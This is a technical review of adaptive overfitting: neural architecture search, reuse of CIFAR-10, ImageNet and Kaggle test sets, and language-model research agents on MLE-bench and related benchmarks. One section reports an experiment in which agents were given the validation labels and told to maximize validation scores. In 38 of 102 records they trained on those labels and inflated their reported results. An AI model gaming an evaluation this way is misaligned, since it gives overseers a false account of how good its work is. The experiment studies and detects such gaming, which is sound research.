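DARTS did far worse on this benchmark than such rankings would suggest. In *DARTS without a Validation Set* (Fil, Ru and colleagues, 2021), its architectures averaged 65.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and often consisted only of skip connections. The team then replaced the validation loss with the sum of training losses over 100 steps, which rewards architectures that learn quickly, and reached 92.7%. However, the validation set may not have caused the poor result, because three other methods with shared weights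 scored between 91.1% and 93.8%, and at least one of them chose architectures by validation accuracy. On another benchmark, which has no skip connections, DARTS reached 93.4% and the version without a validation set only 87.9%.

Why DARTS favours skip connections remains unclear. A common explanation is that they help a network learn quickly, and the one-step approximation in DARTS favours architectures that do so. Fil and colleagues object that their own version of DARTS favours fast learning even more, yet it avoided skip connections in the original search space.

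Depth is another source of mismatch, since DARTS searches with eight layers but builds the final network with 20. When Fil and colleagues applied their change to DrNAS, a related method, the error of eight-layer final networks fell from 4.47% to 4.35%, a difference well within the variation between runs. But the error of 20-layer final networks rose from 2.46% to 2.90%. Searching with 20 layers from the start lowered the error of a simpler version of DARTS only slightly, from 3.00% to 2.89%.

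### How much each failure explains

In the local-search study, sampling error on the validation images accounts for the whole effect, because the weights were the same in both evaluations. The collapse of DARTS on NAS-Bench-201 is much too large for sampling error to explain. Suppose a search had chosen among 15,625 fixed networks by their scores on 10,000 validation images. With 95% probability, every score would be within 2.6 points of the true accuracy, so the winner could be at most 5.2 points worse than the best network. DARTS ended 26 to 28 points below the other three methods. Sampling error could therefore explain at most about a fifth of the loss, and its real share was probably smaller, because Oymak and colleagues found that validation and test error agreed closely.

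The division is less certain for the milder failures in Zela's experiments, where differences of one or two points were common. Scoring the shared network on test images throughout those searches would separate the two brackets. Oymak and colleagues did this for the original search space, but the gap they measured grew late in the search, so there may have been some overfitting to the validation images.

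These experiments date from 2019 to 2021, and recent theory still uses the same two-level objective. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) describes the upper level as scoring a fixed architecture after its weights have been trained. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) also calls for evaluating each candidate with weights trained for its own architecture. DARTS only approximates this, so a guarantee for the exact two-level problem doesn't automatically apply to DARTS. *Fine-grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) tests its theory on hyperparameters, with validation and test data from the same distribution. That setting can reveal sampling error but not the effect of switching to a deeper network.

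Proxy mismatch also seems to be smaller where people have adjusted the method to the task. Zela and colleagues made DARTS more robust by running the search with several strengths of regularization and keeping the best result. In the full search space, their version did no better than the original on CIFAR-10 (2.95% error against 2.91%), the dataset on which Liu and colleagues had developed DARTS. On CIFAR-100, in the same space, it cut the error from 20.6% to 18.0%.

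## Human reuse of public benchmarks

To check whether years of reuse have made a test set unreliable, researchers need new examples of the same kind. They had none in reserve for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so they collected new ones by repeating the original process as closely as they could.

### New images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The CIFAR-10 images came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures whose makers had entered about 75,000 nouns into search engines. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new set of about 2,000 images from the same collection. They first worked out how often each noun occurs in CIFAR-10, because a class's contents are not obvious from its name. The most common noun in the "airplane" class, for example, is "stealth bomber". One team member then picked unused pictures in the same proportions,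 following the original labelling instructions, and another removed the doubtful ones. They ran no classifier on the new images until the set was complete.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* tested classifiers on 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the photo site ImageNet had used. Paid online workers judged what each photograph showed. The table compares accuracy on the old and new images. The old-style methods date from before convolutional networks became dominant. The slope is the accuracy gain on the new images for each point gained on the old ones.

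| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new test images | 10,000 and 2,000 | 50,000 and 10,000 |
| Best model on the old images | 98.4% → 95.5% | 82.9% → 72.2% |
| Old-style method | 85.6% → 73.1% | 35.1% → 24.1% |
| Slope, with 95% interval | 1.69 (1.63–1.76) | 1.11 (1.07–1.19) |

A model's drop from old to new images has three parts:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{old}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{new}} = (\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{old}} - A) + (A - A') + (A' - \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{new}}),$$

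where A is its true accuracy on images of the old kind and A′ its true accuracy on images of the new kind. The first bracket is the effect of reuse, together with any luck on the old images. The second measures how much harder the new kind of image is, and the third is sampling error, which is only about a point here. A single model can't show how the drop divides between the first two brackets. But later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test images, so if reuse were the main cause, they should have dropped further. They dropped less, and the ranking of models hardly changed.

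A slope above 1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a harder test set can produce one even without reuse. A classifier with 98% accuracy has fewer borderline images to lose than one with 85%, so its accuracy falls less when the images get harder. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* includes a simple model in which every image has a difficulty and every classifier has a skill. If the new images are harder by a constant amount, all classifiers fall by the same distance on a bell-curve scale, $\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{accuracy})$. One can then check whether newer classifiers fell further on this scale than older ones.

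On CIFAR-10, the best model's accuracy fell exactly as far as the old-style method's drop predicts. The shift that takes the old-style method from 85.6% to 73.1% would take the best model from 98.4% to 95.5%, which is what it scored. On ImageNet, a good baseline is AlexNet, which won the 2012 contest, because its creators developed it on an earlier edition of the data, as *Rip van Winkle's Razor* points out. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The same shift would take the best model from 82.9% to 73.7%, but it scored 72.2%. Reuse might explain the missing 1.5 points, but so might a slightly wider spread of difficulty among the new images, and the score itself is uncertain by about 0.9 points either way.

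This comparison also helps answer an objection the team raised itself. Reuse might inflate every model's score by about the same amount, in which case the slope would not reveal it. Publication could have this effect, because researchers tend to publish models that did well on the old images, and those scores would all include some luck. AlexNet's score should include little of this luck, yet its accuracy fell by 12.5 points, more than the best model's did.

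Most of the drop must then come from a difference in the images. The team made three versions of the new ImageNet set, which differed in how many workers had agreed that an image showed the object. Compared with accuracy on the old images, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version closest to the original, 3.2 points lower on a stricter one, and 2.1 points higher on the strictest. Differences in data cleaning could therefore easily hide a reuse effect of about a point in either direction.

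A third replication used MNIST, a much older collection of handwritten digits. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) reports that Yadav and Bottou released a new MNIST test set in 2019 and observed no overfitting.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle contests largely avoid the problem of a changed distribution because Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Contestants submit predictions for the whole test set without knowing which cases are in which part. They see only their public scores during the contest, and the private scores decide the winner, so the public part works like a validation set and the private part like a test set.

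Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, used these scores to examine 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. Publication can't distort this comparison, because the records include the failed attempts as well. Accuracy was the measure in 34 contests. For each of these, the team averaged public minus private accuracy over all submissions. Most averages lay within 2 points of zero, about equally often on either side. Five contests had larger positive differences:

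| Contest | Likely reason |
|---|---|
| 12598 | Public and private cases didn't come from the same distribution |
| 3641 | About 4,000 brain recordings, but from only seven people |
| 12681 | 90 public cases |
| 12349 | 209 private cases |
| 5903 | 100 private cases |

Roelofs and colleagues don't count these as adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap narrowed among the very best submissions. That is reasonable for judging whether large, well-run contests can be trusted. But the contests they set aside because their test sets were small most resemble an automated search on a few hundred validation rows. Those contests provide little evidence either way, since 100 private cases give a standard error of about 4 percentage points for a classifier that is right 80% of the time.

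The evidence is less clear for the top submissions. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, which drew 24,532 submissions, the top tenth by public score did about a percentage point worse on the private cases. With 59,657 public cases and accuracies around 55%, a single public score has a standard error of 0.2 points, and picking the best of 24,532 equally good, independent entries would inflate the public score by about 0.8 points. Selection luck therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, and either the contestants had adapted to the public cases or the public and private cases differed slightly. In a speech-recognition contest, the top submissions did better on the private cases by a similar amount.

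The team also compared each submission's gap with the gaps that random re-splitting of the test cases would produce. In the four largest accuracy contests, big gaps were mostly more common than chance would predict. They were most common in the top tenth and least common among teams' first submissions, as adaptation or selection would produce. However, the calculation treats each submission as if it had its own random split, so a cluster of similar entries can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The study contains small signs of overfitting, and these mixed results explain why later papers have summarized it in opposite ways.

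Blum and Hardt found no overfitting in an earlier contest on judging photographs, which had 3,600 public and 8,400 private cases. The top 50 submissions did slightly better on the private cases than on the public ones. But Blum and Hardt chose those 50 by private score, which favours entries that were lucky on the private cases and would hide a small amount of overfitting.

The clearest exception comes from a contest on Higgs boson data with close to 2,000 participants. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth on the private one. The team had said that it was adjusting its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, which is very close to running an automated search directly on the leaderboard. A plot of that score has a sharp peak that is absent from the private data.

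*MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on old Kaggle contests, reports that submissions sometimes overfit the public leaderboards, so it grades agents against the private ones. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots several contests with large differences between public and private scores, but it picked some of them for having the largest average differences, so the plots don't show how common such differences are.

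There is much less evidence beyond classification. *MS MARCO* (2021) reports that the system that led a search-engine benchmark on 5,793 public queries came third or fourth on average on private queries, depending on the measure, but only 45 queries were private. Roelofs and colleagues left out regression. Fregonara and colleagues mention a suggestion that adaptive overfitting may be worse there, whereas Schröder's experiments with Bayesian optimization suggested that it is weak.

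### Similar models and many classes

At the worst-case rate of $\sqrt{T/n}$, a test set would become useless once people had tried about as many models as it has cases. Researchers have proposed several reasons why this doesn't happen, and some apply equally to automated search.

Mania's team measured how often two models are both right or both wrong about the same image. Across all 2,145 pairs from 66 ImageNet models, this agreement averaged 85%. It would be 62% if the models had the same accuracies but their errors were unrelated. All 66 models were right about the same 27.8% of images and wrong about the same 4.7%. At the models' average accuracy of 75.6%, an agreement of 85% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between their errors. In the formula for the best of many equal candidates, this correlation lowers the bias by a little over a third.

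The team then calculated how many models one could score on 50,000 images and still have a 95% chance that every score is within one point of its true value. The table gives the results for models fixed in advance.

| Assumption | Models |
|---|---|
| None about similarity | 257,397 |
| Every pair agrees on at least 85% of images | About 1 million |
| Also, some images are easy for all models and errors on the rest are independent | About 100 million |

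Arora and Zhang object that the last assumption is hard to verify. Mania and colleagues acknowledge that real models don't err independently on hard images, but argue that the remaining similarity should only raise the number. A bigger difficulty is that even the first row far exceeds the hundreds of published ImageNet results, so there was little to explain for models fixed in advance. When models are chosen adaptively, the guarantee requires similarity among all the models researchers might have submitted after any possible sequence of scores, and the 66 real models are a tiny sample of those.

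Model similarity also doesn't distinguish human benchmark reuse from automated search. When the team ran DARTS on CIFAR-10, 20 randomly chosen candidates had an average accuracy of 96.8% and agreed on 97.5% of images, which again gives an error correlation of about 0.6. Similarity can therefore protect automated search too, although searches over many different kinds of classifier may produce less similar candidates. In Bayesian optimization, correlated errors can also do harm, because the surrogate can learn them.

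The number of classes matters because a wrong guess reveals less when there are many alternatives. If a two-class prediction is wrong, the right answer is obvious, whereas with 1,000 classes a wrong guess rules out only one and leaves 999. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt prove that, for an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the labels, the bias after k queries is at most of order

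$$\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{k \log n}{nm}},\ \frac{k \log n}{n}\right\}$$

with m classes and n cases. While the first term is the larger, the attacker needs about m times as many queries for the same bias.

Real researchers start with a good model, which removes much of this protection. Feldman's team attacked ImageNet using a standard model that classified 75% of the images correctly. Their best attack considered only the model's top few guesses for each image, and limiting it to two guesses makes the problem nearly a two-class one. The attack raised accuracy by about 3 points after 5,000 queries. That is a small gain for a deliberate attack, and an honest researcher would presumably gain less.

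But having many classes can't be the main reason overfitting was mild on Kaggle. Forty of the 120 contests used AUROC, normally a measure for two-class tasks, and Roelofs and colleagues saw much the same pattern in those contests as in the others. The evidence from automated search is no clearer, since Bayesian optimization added more to the gap on Schröder's multiclass datasets than on the two-class ones. Arora and Zhang also note that the proof relies on an unnatural distribution, so its implications for ImageNet are uncertain.

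### Forgetful analysts and short descriptions

Another explanation is that researchers don't behave like attackers. Zrnic and Hardt (2019) proved better guarantees for analysts who satisfy natural restrictions, such as being unable to make arbitrary use of scores from the distant past. In a simplified case where each new model depended only on the last w scores, the number of possible models at each step would stop growing after w steps, and the worst-case error would grow roughly as $\sqrt{w/n}$ instead of $\sqrt{T/n}$.

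Arora and Zhang consider this hypothesis interesting but untestable. They also note that researchers borrow design ideas and code from published models, so newer models inherit information about the test set. Someone who has never seen a score from five years ago may still use settings that were chosen because of it. Forgetting the scores therefore helps only if they also stop influencing the designs.

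Blum and Hardt suggested that a research community may work like their Ladder algorithm if it pays attention only to new records. Ignoring other results limits how much information reaches later researchers. Not everyone ignores them, as the Higgs contest shows, and a Bayesian optimization program fits its surrogate to every score, good or bad.

Arora and Zhang's explanation is that successful models have short descriptions. Only $2^k$ models have a description of k bits, so a union bound over all of them limits the error to about $\sqrt{k/n}$, however many queries it took to find the best one. The code and weights of a modern network are far too long for this bound to be useful, so they instead count the bits needed to explain the model to an expert referee, who then trains it from scratch. The referee knows everything that people knew when the test set was created and nothing since, and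 is named after Rip van Winkle, who slept for twenty years in the story.

An instruction such as "train with momentum 0.9" is cheap, because the technique is older than ImageNet. Batch normalization, a later technique for stabilizing training, needs a full explanation. It may have become popular precisely because it did well on ImageNet's test images, so the referee can't know of it in advance. With N test images, a test error of $\hat{p}$ and a description of k bits, the bound on the true error p* is the solution of

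$$p^{*} = \hat{p} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln 2\; p^{*}(1-p^{*})\left(k + \log_2(C/\delta)\right)}{N}},$$

where C is the maximum length they allow, here 5,000 bits, and δ is the 5% probability that the bound fails. The table gives their results for two well-known ImageNet networks, using the shorter of their two ways of counting. The errors are top-5 errors, which count an answer as wrong only if the correct class isn't among the model's five best guesses.

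| | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-264 |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | 4.49% | 5.29% |
| Description length if the referee knows AlexNet | 426 bits | 362 bits |
| Bound on true error if the referee knows AlexNet | 7.39% | 8.08% |
| Description length if the referee doesn't know AlexNet | 729 bits | 741 bits |
| Bound on true error if the referee doesn't know AlexNet | 8.49% | 9.55% |

For ResNet-152, reuse can thus have hidden at most 2.9 to 4.0 points of error, whereas worst-case theory guarantees almost nothing. This bound is still several times larger than the 0.8-point difference between the two networks, so it can't guarantee that their ranking is right. The bit count also depends on judgement. Letting the referee know AlexNet's training methods saves hundreds of bits, but Arora and Zhang say only that AlexNet might be independent of the 2012 test data.

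Configurations found by automated search can also have short descriptions. Ten hyperparameters with 32 possible values each take only 50 bits. But with 500 validation rows and a validation error of 15%, the same formula still allows a true error of about 36%. The guarantee for ImageNet depends as much on its 50,000 images as on the short description. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) has since tested the explanation experimentally with research agents and reports results that support it.

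### How much of the contrast comes from set size

A simpler possible explanation is that public benchmarks usually have far more test cases than the validation sets in tuning studies. The table shows how the number of test cases affects the noise, assuming an accuracy of 85% throughout. The last column gives the bias of the best score among 1,000 equally good, independent entries.

| Evaluation data | Cases | Standard error (points) | Bias of the best (points) |
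|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest validation sets in Schröder's study | 100 | 3.6 | 11.6 |
| Largest in the main part of that study | 500 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| Speech-recognition contest, public part | 3,171 | 0.63 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 0.36 | 1.2 |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Kaggle accuracy contest with the most submissions, public part | 249,344 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

On two-class datasets with 500 validation rows, Bayesian optimization had an average gap of 2.0 points, or about 1.25 standard errors at this accuracy. If researchers had overfitted ImageNet by the same number of standard errors, the gap would be between 0.2 and 0.3 points, too small for the replication to detect within a drop of 11 points. Relative to the noise, people may have overfitted as much as the programs did, or more.

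Automated searches also seem to overfit less on larger sets. With about 11,000 CIFAR-10 images in each half, Fregonara's random searches had average gaps below 0.2 points. Schröder's gaps also shrank as the validation set grew, though more slowly for Bayesian optimization than for random search. Set size probably explains most of the contrast, but adaptive search may remain at a disadvantage even on larger sets. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test cases to protect against adaptive overfitting. Their evidence comes from contests in which people made the submissions, and a program that can query the set without limit might need more.

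Human and automated search also overlap. Kaggle contestants and ImageNet researchers routinely use automated tuning, but they usually run it on data held back from the training set and send only a few results to the leaderboard. Kaggle reinforces this by limiting daily submissions. If a contestant's program overfits its own validation rows, the model does worse on both the public and private cases, so the gap between those two scores does not measure this overfitting.

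Two networks designed by architecture search, PNASNet and NASNet, ranked first and fourth on the old ImageNet images and third and first on the new ones. They transferred about as well as networks designed by hand, which shows that a final comparison on ImageNet's test images remained informative. But architecture searches normally score their candidates on images held back from the training set, and the new rankings don't show how inflated those scores were.

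## Language-model agents that run machine-learning experiments

A research agent consists of a language model that can write and run code and a program that keeps it working on one task. Bertran and colleagues gave their agent a training script and told it to repeat a loop: propose a change, edit the script, train a model, check the validation result, and keep the change if the result improved or undo it if not. Automated tuning follows the same steps, and an agent can go through several hundred rounds without human help. But Bayesian optimization bases its proposals mainly on earlier scores, whereas a language model has learned from a great deal of human writing about machine learning and can start from a standard recipe.

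Research agents are a useful middle case between automated tuning and human benchmark use. Standard recipes became standard because they work on many datasets, so an agent that keeps to them has less opportunity to overfit one validation set. But an agent can write almost any program, including one that memorizes answers, while the searches run by Schröder's team could only combine 17 classifiers with a few other components.

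Agents also let researchers control which validation scores an experimenter has seen. A fresh copy of an agent has no information about an earlier run except what its prompt contains, whereas a human researcher can't forget a score. Bertran and colleagues used this to test Arora and Zhang's idea that benchmark results remain valid on new data because successful models have short descriptions.

### Passing a strategy through a short prompt

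The experiment had three roles, each played by a separate copy of Claude Opus. An explorer searched for good models and saw only a validation score for each. Whenever it got a new best score, a compressor read its notes and code and described the winning strategy in at most 64 tokens (words or parts of words), and again in at most 32. A reproducer then trained a model from scratch using the description and the training data, without access to the validation data or the explorer's code.

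The descriptions look like notes between colleagues. One for a sentiment classifier lists a pretrained network, a learning rate and a batch size. One for a language model starts with "12L 768", meaning 12 layers of width 768, and continues in the same shorthand.

A reproduction counted as a success if its validation result was at most 5% worse, in relative terms, than the explorer's. The counts were the same for 32 and 64 tokens.

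| Task | Validation cases | Records reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting income from census data | 50,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Classifying synthetic gene-expression data | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Judging the sentiment of film reviews | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 25,000 | 5 of 7 |
| Classifying CIFAR-10 images | 5,000 | 7 of 8 |
| Generating images like those in CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 5 of 5 |
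| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | 5,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Modelling Wikipedia text | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 |

38 of 41 records survived. The explorer's validation results also stayed close to its results on a holdout set it never saw. For one language model with about 30 non-default choices, the team kept shortening the description. Performance held as the description shrank to 16 tokens but collapsed at 8, when the description no longer had room for the batch size and two details of the architecture.

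The 5% criterion is loose for accurate classifiers. If the explorer reached 94%, a reproducer could score about 4.5 points lower and still pass, so the test would miss overfitting as large as that produced by Bayesian optimization in Schröder's study. Reproducers with a blank prompt averaged 91.1% on film reviews and 79.2% on the census data. Explorers in a later experiment on the same tasks reached 94.3% and 81.9%, so reproducers with a blank prompt would probably have passed on both. The gene-expression task is more informative, because reproducers with a blank prompt scored 61.8% and the explorer in the later experiment reached 74.9%. The short description for that task must have contained much of what the explorer had learned.

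A short description also limits overfitting mathematically. If the description has at most B tokens from a vocabulary of size |V|, there are at most $|V|^{B+1}$ possible descriptions, and therefore at most that many models the reproducer could build from the same training data and random seeds. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then give, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$|\widehat{\mathrm{val}}(h_m) - \mathrm{true}(h_m)| \le \sqrt{\frac{(B+1)\ln|V| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

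for the model $h_m$ that the reproducer builds from description m. With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 validation cases, the bound is about 20 percentage points at 95% confidence. With 50,000 cases it is about 6. Bertran and colleagues call it loose, since it treats every string of 32 tokens as equally likely, although most strings are gibberish. It also covers only the reproducer's model. The case for the explorer's model is indirect: if a strategy works equally well after passing through so few words, the explorer probably didn't depend on much detail about the validation set.

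A further weakness is that the reproducer, Claude, has presumably read about many of the methods that did well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, whereas Arora and Zhang's referee knows nothing discovered after the test set was created. Information that the field extracted from those images therefore takes no tokens to convey. The holdout set can't expose this inherited overfitting either, because the team made its validation and holdout sets by splitting the standard evaluation data in half. Bertran and colleagues discuss the related danger that the model has memorized validation examples. They note that explorers improved over many rounds and that very short prompts failed, which is evidence against a complete leak, and they suggest repeating the experiment on data newer than the model. The synthetic gene data come closest to that, and all four of the records there survived.

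### Replacing the score with one bit

In the second experiment, the explorer no longer saw scores. After each query it learned only whether the new model had beaten the best one so far. This feedback rule is a stricter version of Blum and Hardt's Ladder.

The restriction makes it possible to count every model the explorer could have ended up with. Fix the training data and the agent's random choices, so that its behaviour depends only on the replies. The first model always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat. The model that makes the j-th improvement then depends only on where the improvements fell, and there are at most

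$$N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

ways to place the other j − 1 among the remaining T − 1 queries. The same two inequalities give a margin of error for that model's validation accuracy:

$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}.$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the probability of failure allowed at the j-th improvement. Before each run, Bertran and colleagues set a limit of 50 queries and seven improvements, and they divided the 5% total failure probability equally among the seven improvements. For 5,000 validation cases, the formula gives the following margins.

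| Improvement j | Possible models $N_j$ | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 49 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 1,176 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 211,876 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

The same counting argument shows how much one-bit replies help. If each reply gave the exact accuracy on 5,000 cases, it could take 5,001 values, and the margin after 50 queries would be about 20 points. With one-bit replies and no limit on improvements, the margin would be 6.1 points, compared with 2.8 for 50 models fixed in advance. With the limit, letting the agent adapt to every reply therefore widens the guaranteed margin by about two points.

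On all eight tasks, explorers given one-bit feedback did as well on holdout data as those given scores, or slightly better, averaged over three runs each. Bertran and colleagues conclude that the useful part of the feedback is coarse, because an agent often chooses between quite different strategies whose effects are large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer. Another reason may be that an agent can set aside some of its training data and compute any number of exact scores on it without weakening the bound. Kaggle contestants do the same when they tune locally and submit rarely.

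For the five classification tasks, a sharper inequality reduces the margins of the final models to between 1.0 and 2.5 points. The measured differences between validation and holdout accuracy were 0.0 to 1.9 points, all within these margins, but the models may still have overfit somewhat. With two sets of 5,000 cases, the difference due to chance has a standard error of at most one point, and less for accurate models or larger sets, so a difference of 1.9 points is somewhat large to be due to chance alone.

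### Agents that can open the validation data

Bertran and colleagues also tried to make their agents overfit. They put the validation examples and labels in the explorer's workspace and told it to maximize validation performance by any means. They made overfitting easier on several tasks. For CIFAR-10, they cut the validation set from 5,000 images to 200 and made 10% of the training and validation labels wrong.

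At 38 of 102 records, the validation result was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the holdout result. The agents had trained on the validation data. Some fine-tuned a finished model on it, some mixed it into the training set, and some used it alone for a second phase of training. When the team compressed these strategies into 128 tokens, the reproducers matched the holdout results instead of the inflated validation results. Failure to reproduce flagged all 38 overfitted records and 6 of the other 64.

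The perfect detection rate is unsurprising. A reproducer without validation data can't train on it, so its validation result is a fair estimate of the strategy's quality. If the explorer's validation result is at least 10% better than its holdout result, and the reproducer performs about as well as the explorer did on holdout data, the 5% alarm must go off. The experiment confirms that compression detects agents that train on the validation data, but it provides little evidence about subtler overfitting, where an agent sees only scores and gains a point or two from lucky ones.

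The team changed the instructions and the access together, and on some tasks the size of the validation set as well, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most. Access was certainly necessary, since every exploit used the validation examples directly. It is unclear whether agents with the same access but neutral instructions would also have trained on those examples. On the smallest set, luck alone could produce much of a 10% gap. If 100 independent classifiers each had a true accuracy of 80%, the best score among them on 200 images would be about 7 points too high, or about 9% in relative terms.

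### Overfitting or bad scoring on MLE-bench

Studies using MLE-bench disagree about why agents get worse when they run for too long. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo and colleagues, 2025) compared an agent's chosen submission with the one that had the best test score. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports that choosing by test score raised the share of runs that earned a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Earlier work had attributed the decline in long runs to overfitting, but the AIRA2 team, which includes many of the same people, now attributes it to unreliable evaluation.

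The 9- to 13-point difference is inconclusive. Like the gap Δ that Fregonara's team measured, it can't be negative, and it would be positive even if an agent submitted a few random attempts. It includes any luck the winning attempt had on the test cases. Medals also depend on thresholds, so a tiny difference in score can decide whether a run earns one.

AIRA2 is an agent system in which eight workers modify a shared pool of solutions, each on its own graphics processor. In the older setup, agents made their own validation splits, wrote their own scoring code and reported their own results. AIRA2 instead divides the labelled data once into three parts. Agents train on 80%, and a separate program scores their solutions on a hidden 10% to guide the search. The last 10% is used only to choose the final submission. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran the system on 30 contests, three times each, with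 and without this protocol. The table shows the average percentile rank, roughly the share of human entries that the agent beat.

| Time | With the protocol | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 |
| 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 |

(The text of the paper gives differences of 13.0 and 18.4 points for the last two rows, which don't match its own table.)

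Without the protocol, the average rank fell by 0.5 points between 24 and 72 hours, but each average has a standard error of more than 4. The share of runs with a medal rose from 46.5% to 47.5% over the same period. These figures show that the agent stopped improving, but they are weak evidence that it got worse.

The timing supports the AIRA2 team's explanation. Most of the difference appeared within three hours, whereas overfitting through repeated queries should build up as the search goes on. Unreliable scores also do more damage in a search that builds on its own results. At 24 hours, AIRA2 without the protocol ranked below the 64.0 reached by a version that used the protocol but started every attempt from scratch.

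In one of the team's examples, an agent scored its own solutions in a contest to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. It stored the correct outcomes as text, but its scoring function expected the numbers 0, 1 and 2, so the function returned a perfect error of 0.0 for any predictions. A search that relied on this score would have permanently kept the solution as its best. More validation cases would not have corrected the error, because it was systematic.

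But removing the protocol changes who writes the scoring code, whether the splits stay fixed, whether agents can see the labels, and whether a separate set decides the final choice, so the ablation can't show which of these caused the 15-to-20-point difference. Changing splits are probably not the main cause. When Schneider's team gave every configuration a new split, the final choice was sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse, but in those searches the same correct code computed every score.

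To test for overfitting more directly, Hambardzumyan and colleagues kept the protocol but compared choosing the final submission by its score on the set that had guided the search with choosing it by its score on the untouched selection set. The two methods gave almost the same results, and test performance rose throughout the 72 hours with both. The submission with the best test score ranked only about 4 points higher. This is good evidence that reusing the search set for the final choice did little harm.

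The AIRA2 result doesn't show that the agents hadn't adapted to the search set. If all the later solutions had adapted to it, selecting on a fresh set would only mean choosing among adapted solutions. Test performance can also rise while solutions adapt. In Schröder's study, Bayesian optimization found slightly better configurations than random search while its scores became more inflated. Measuring the average gap between search and test scores at each step, as Schröder did, could settle the question. The AIRA2 runs could supply this measurement because AIRA2 scored every solution on all the sets.

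The disagreement is partly about terminology. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe "lucky" splits as evaluation noise and contrast them with true overfitting, but keeping a solution because it was lucky on its split is selection-based overfitting as Schröder and colleagues define it. AIRA2 provides evidence against adaptive overfitting that grows until it makes the results worse, though the team warns that this could still become a problem as agents get more computing time. On contests that need heavy computation, an agent that waits for each experiment to finish tests only about 1 to 20 solutions a day, far fewer than the 250 in Schröder's searches.

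### Choosing among an agent's own submissions

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared several ways of organizing an agent's work on MLE-bench contests within 24 hours. It also measured how far the submission with the best agent-reported validation score fell short of the one with the best test score. Independent attempts that shared no information had a gap of 6.8 percentile points, the largest of any search strategy tested, while one long session in which the agent could keep refining its work had a gap of 1.9. If adaptation to earlier scores were the main problem, the gap should instead have been largest where agents built most on earlier results.

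Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that an agent reuses the same validation code within a session, which makes its scores comparable, while independent attempts each write their own. This explanation fits the AIRA2 results. Similarity between the solutions in a session may also contribute. If a long session produces many variants of one solution, picking the wrong variant makes little difference, whereas separate attempts can differ a great deal.

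They then tested teams of agents on 14 of the contests that were neither too easy nor too hard for current models.

| Setup | Rank of own choice | Rank of best by test score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long session | 66.5 | 69.3 | 2.8 |
| One session with helper agents | 63.6 | 67.4 | 3.8 |
| Three parallel sessions | 67.8 | 71.8 | 4.0 |
| Three parallel sessions that exchange messages | 58.9 | 68.6 | 9.7 |

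The best submission from three sessions was slightly better than the best from one, but about half of that advantage was lost when the final submission was selected. When the sessions exchanged messages, 53% of runs produced a submission that would have earned a medal, but one was selected in only 33% of runs. This gap was almost 20 percentage points, compared with under 5 for a single session, so it is not fixed across research agents at the 9 to 13 points found in Toledo's study. Brilliantov and colleagues don't explain why selection was so much worse with messages.

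*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents the same language model, the same code editor and 100 experiments on each of 18 research tasks. The agents saw only validation results, and the benchmark program scored the model with the best validation result on test data. The table gives the average improvement over the starting code on test data and the average absolute difference between validation and test improvement. Improvement is measured on a scale where 1 is normally the full range from the worst possible result to the best.

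| Agent | Search method | Test improvement | Validation–test difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in four stages | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Autoresearch | Keeps any change that improves the score | 0.192 | 0.033 |
| AIDE | Tree search | 0.178 | 0.027 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolutionary search | 0.151 | 0.045 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Separate ideas, tested one by one | 0.132 | 0.036 |
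| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 | 0.040 |

The differences are 13% to 30% of the improvements, so most of what the agents gained on validation data was probably real. Autoresearch's difference is in the middle of the range, even though it accepts every improvement, however small, which might make it the most likely to fit noise. The agents with the best test results did not clearly overfit more than the others.

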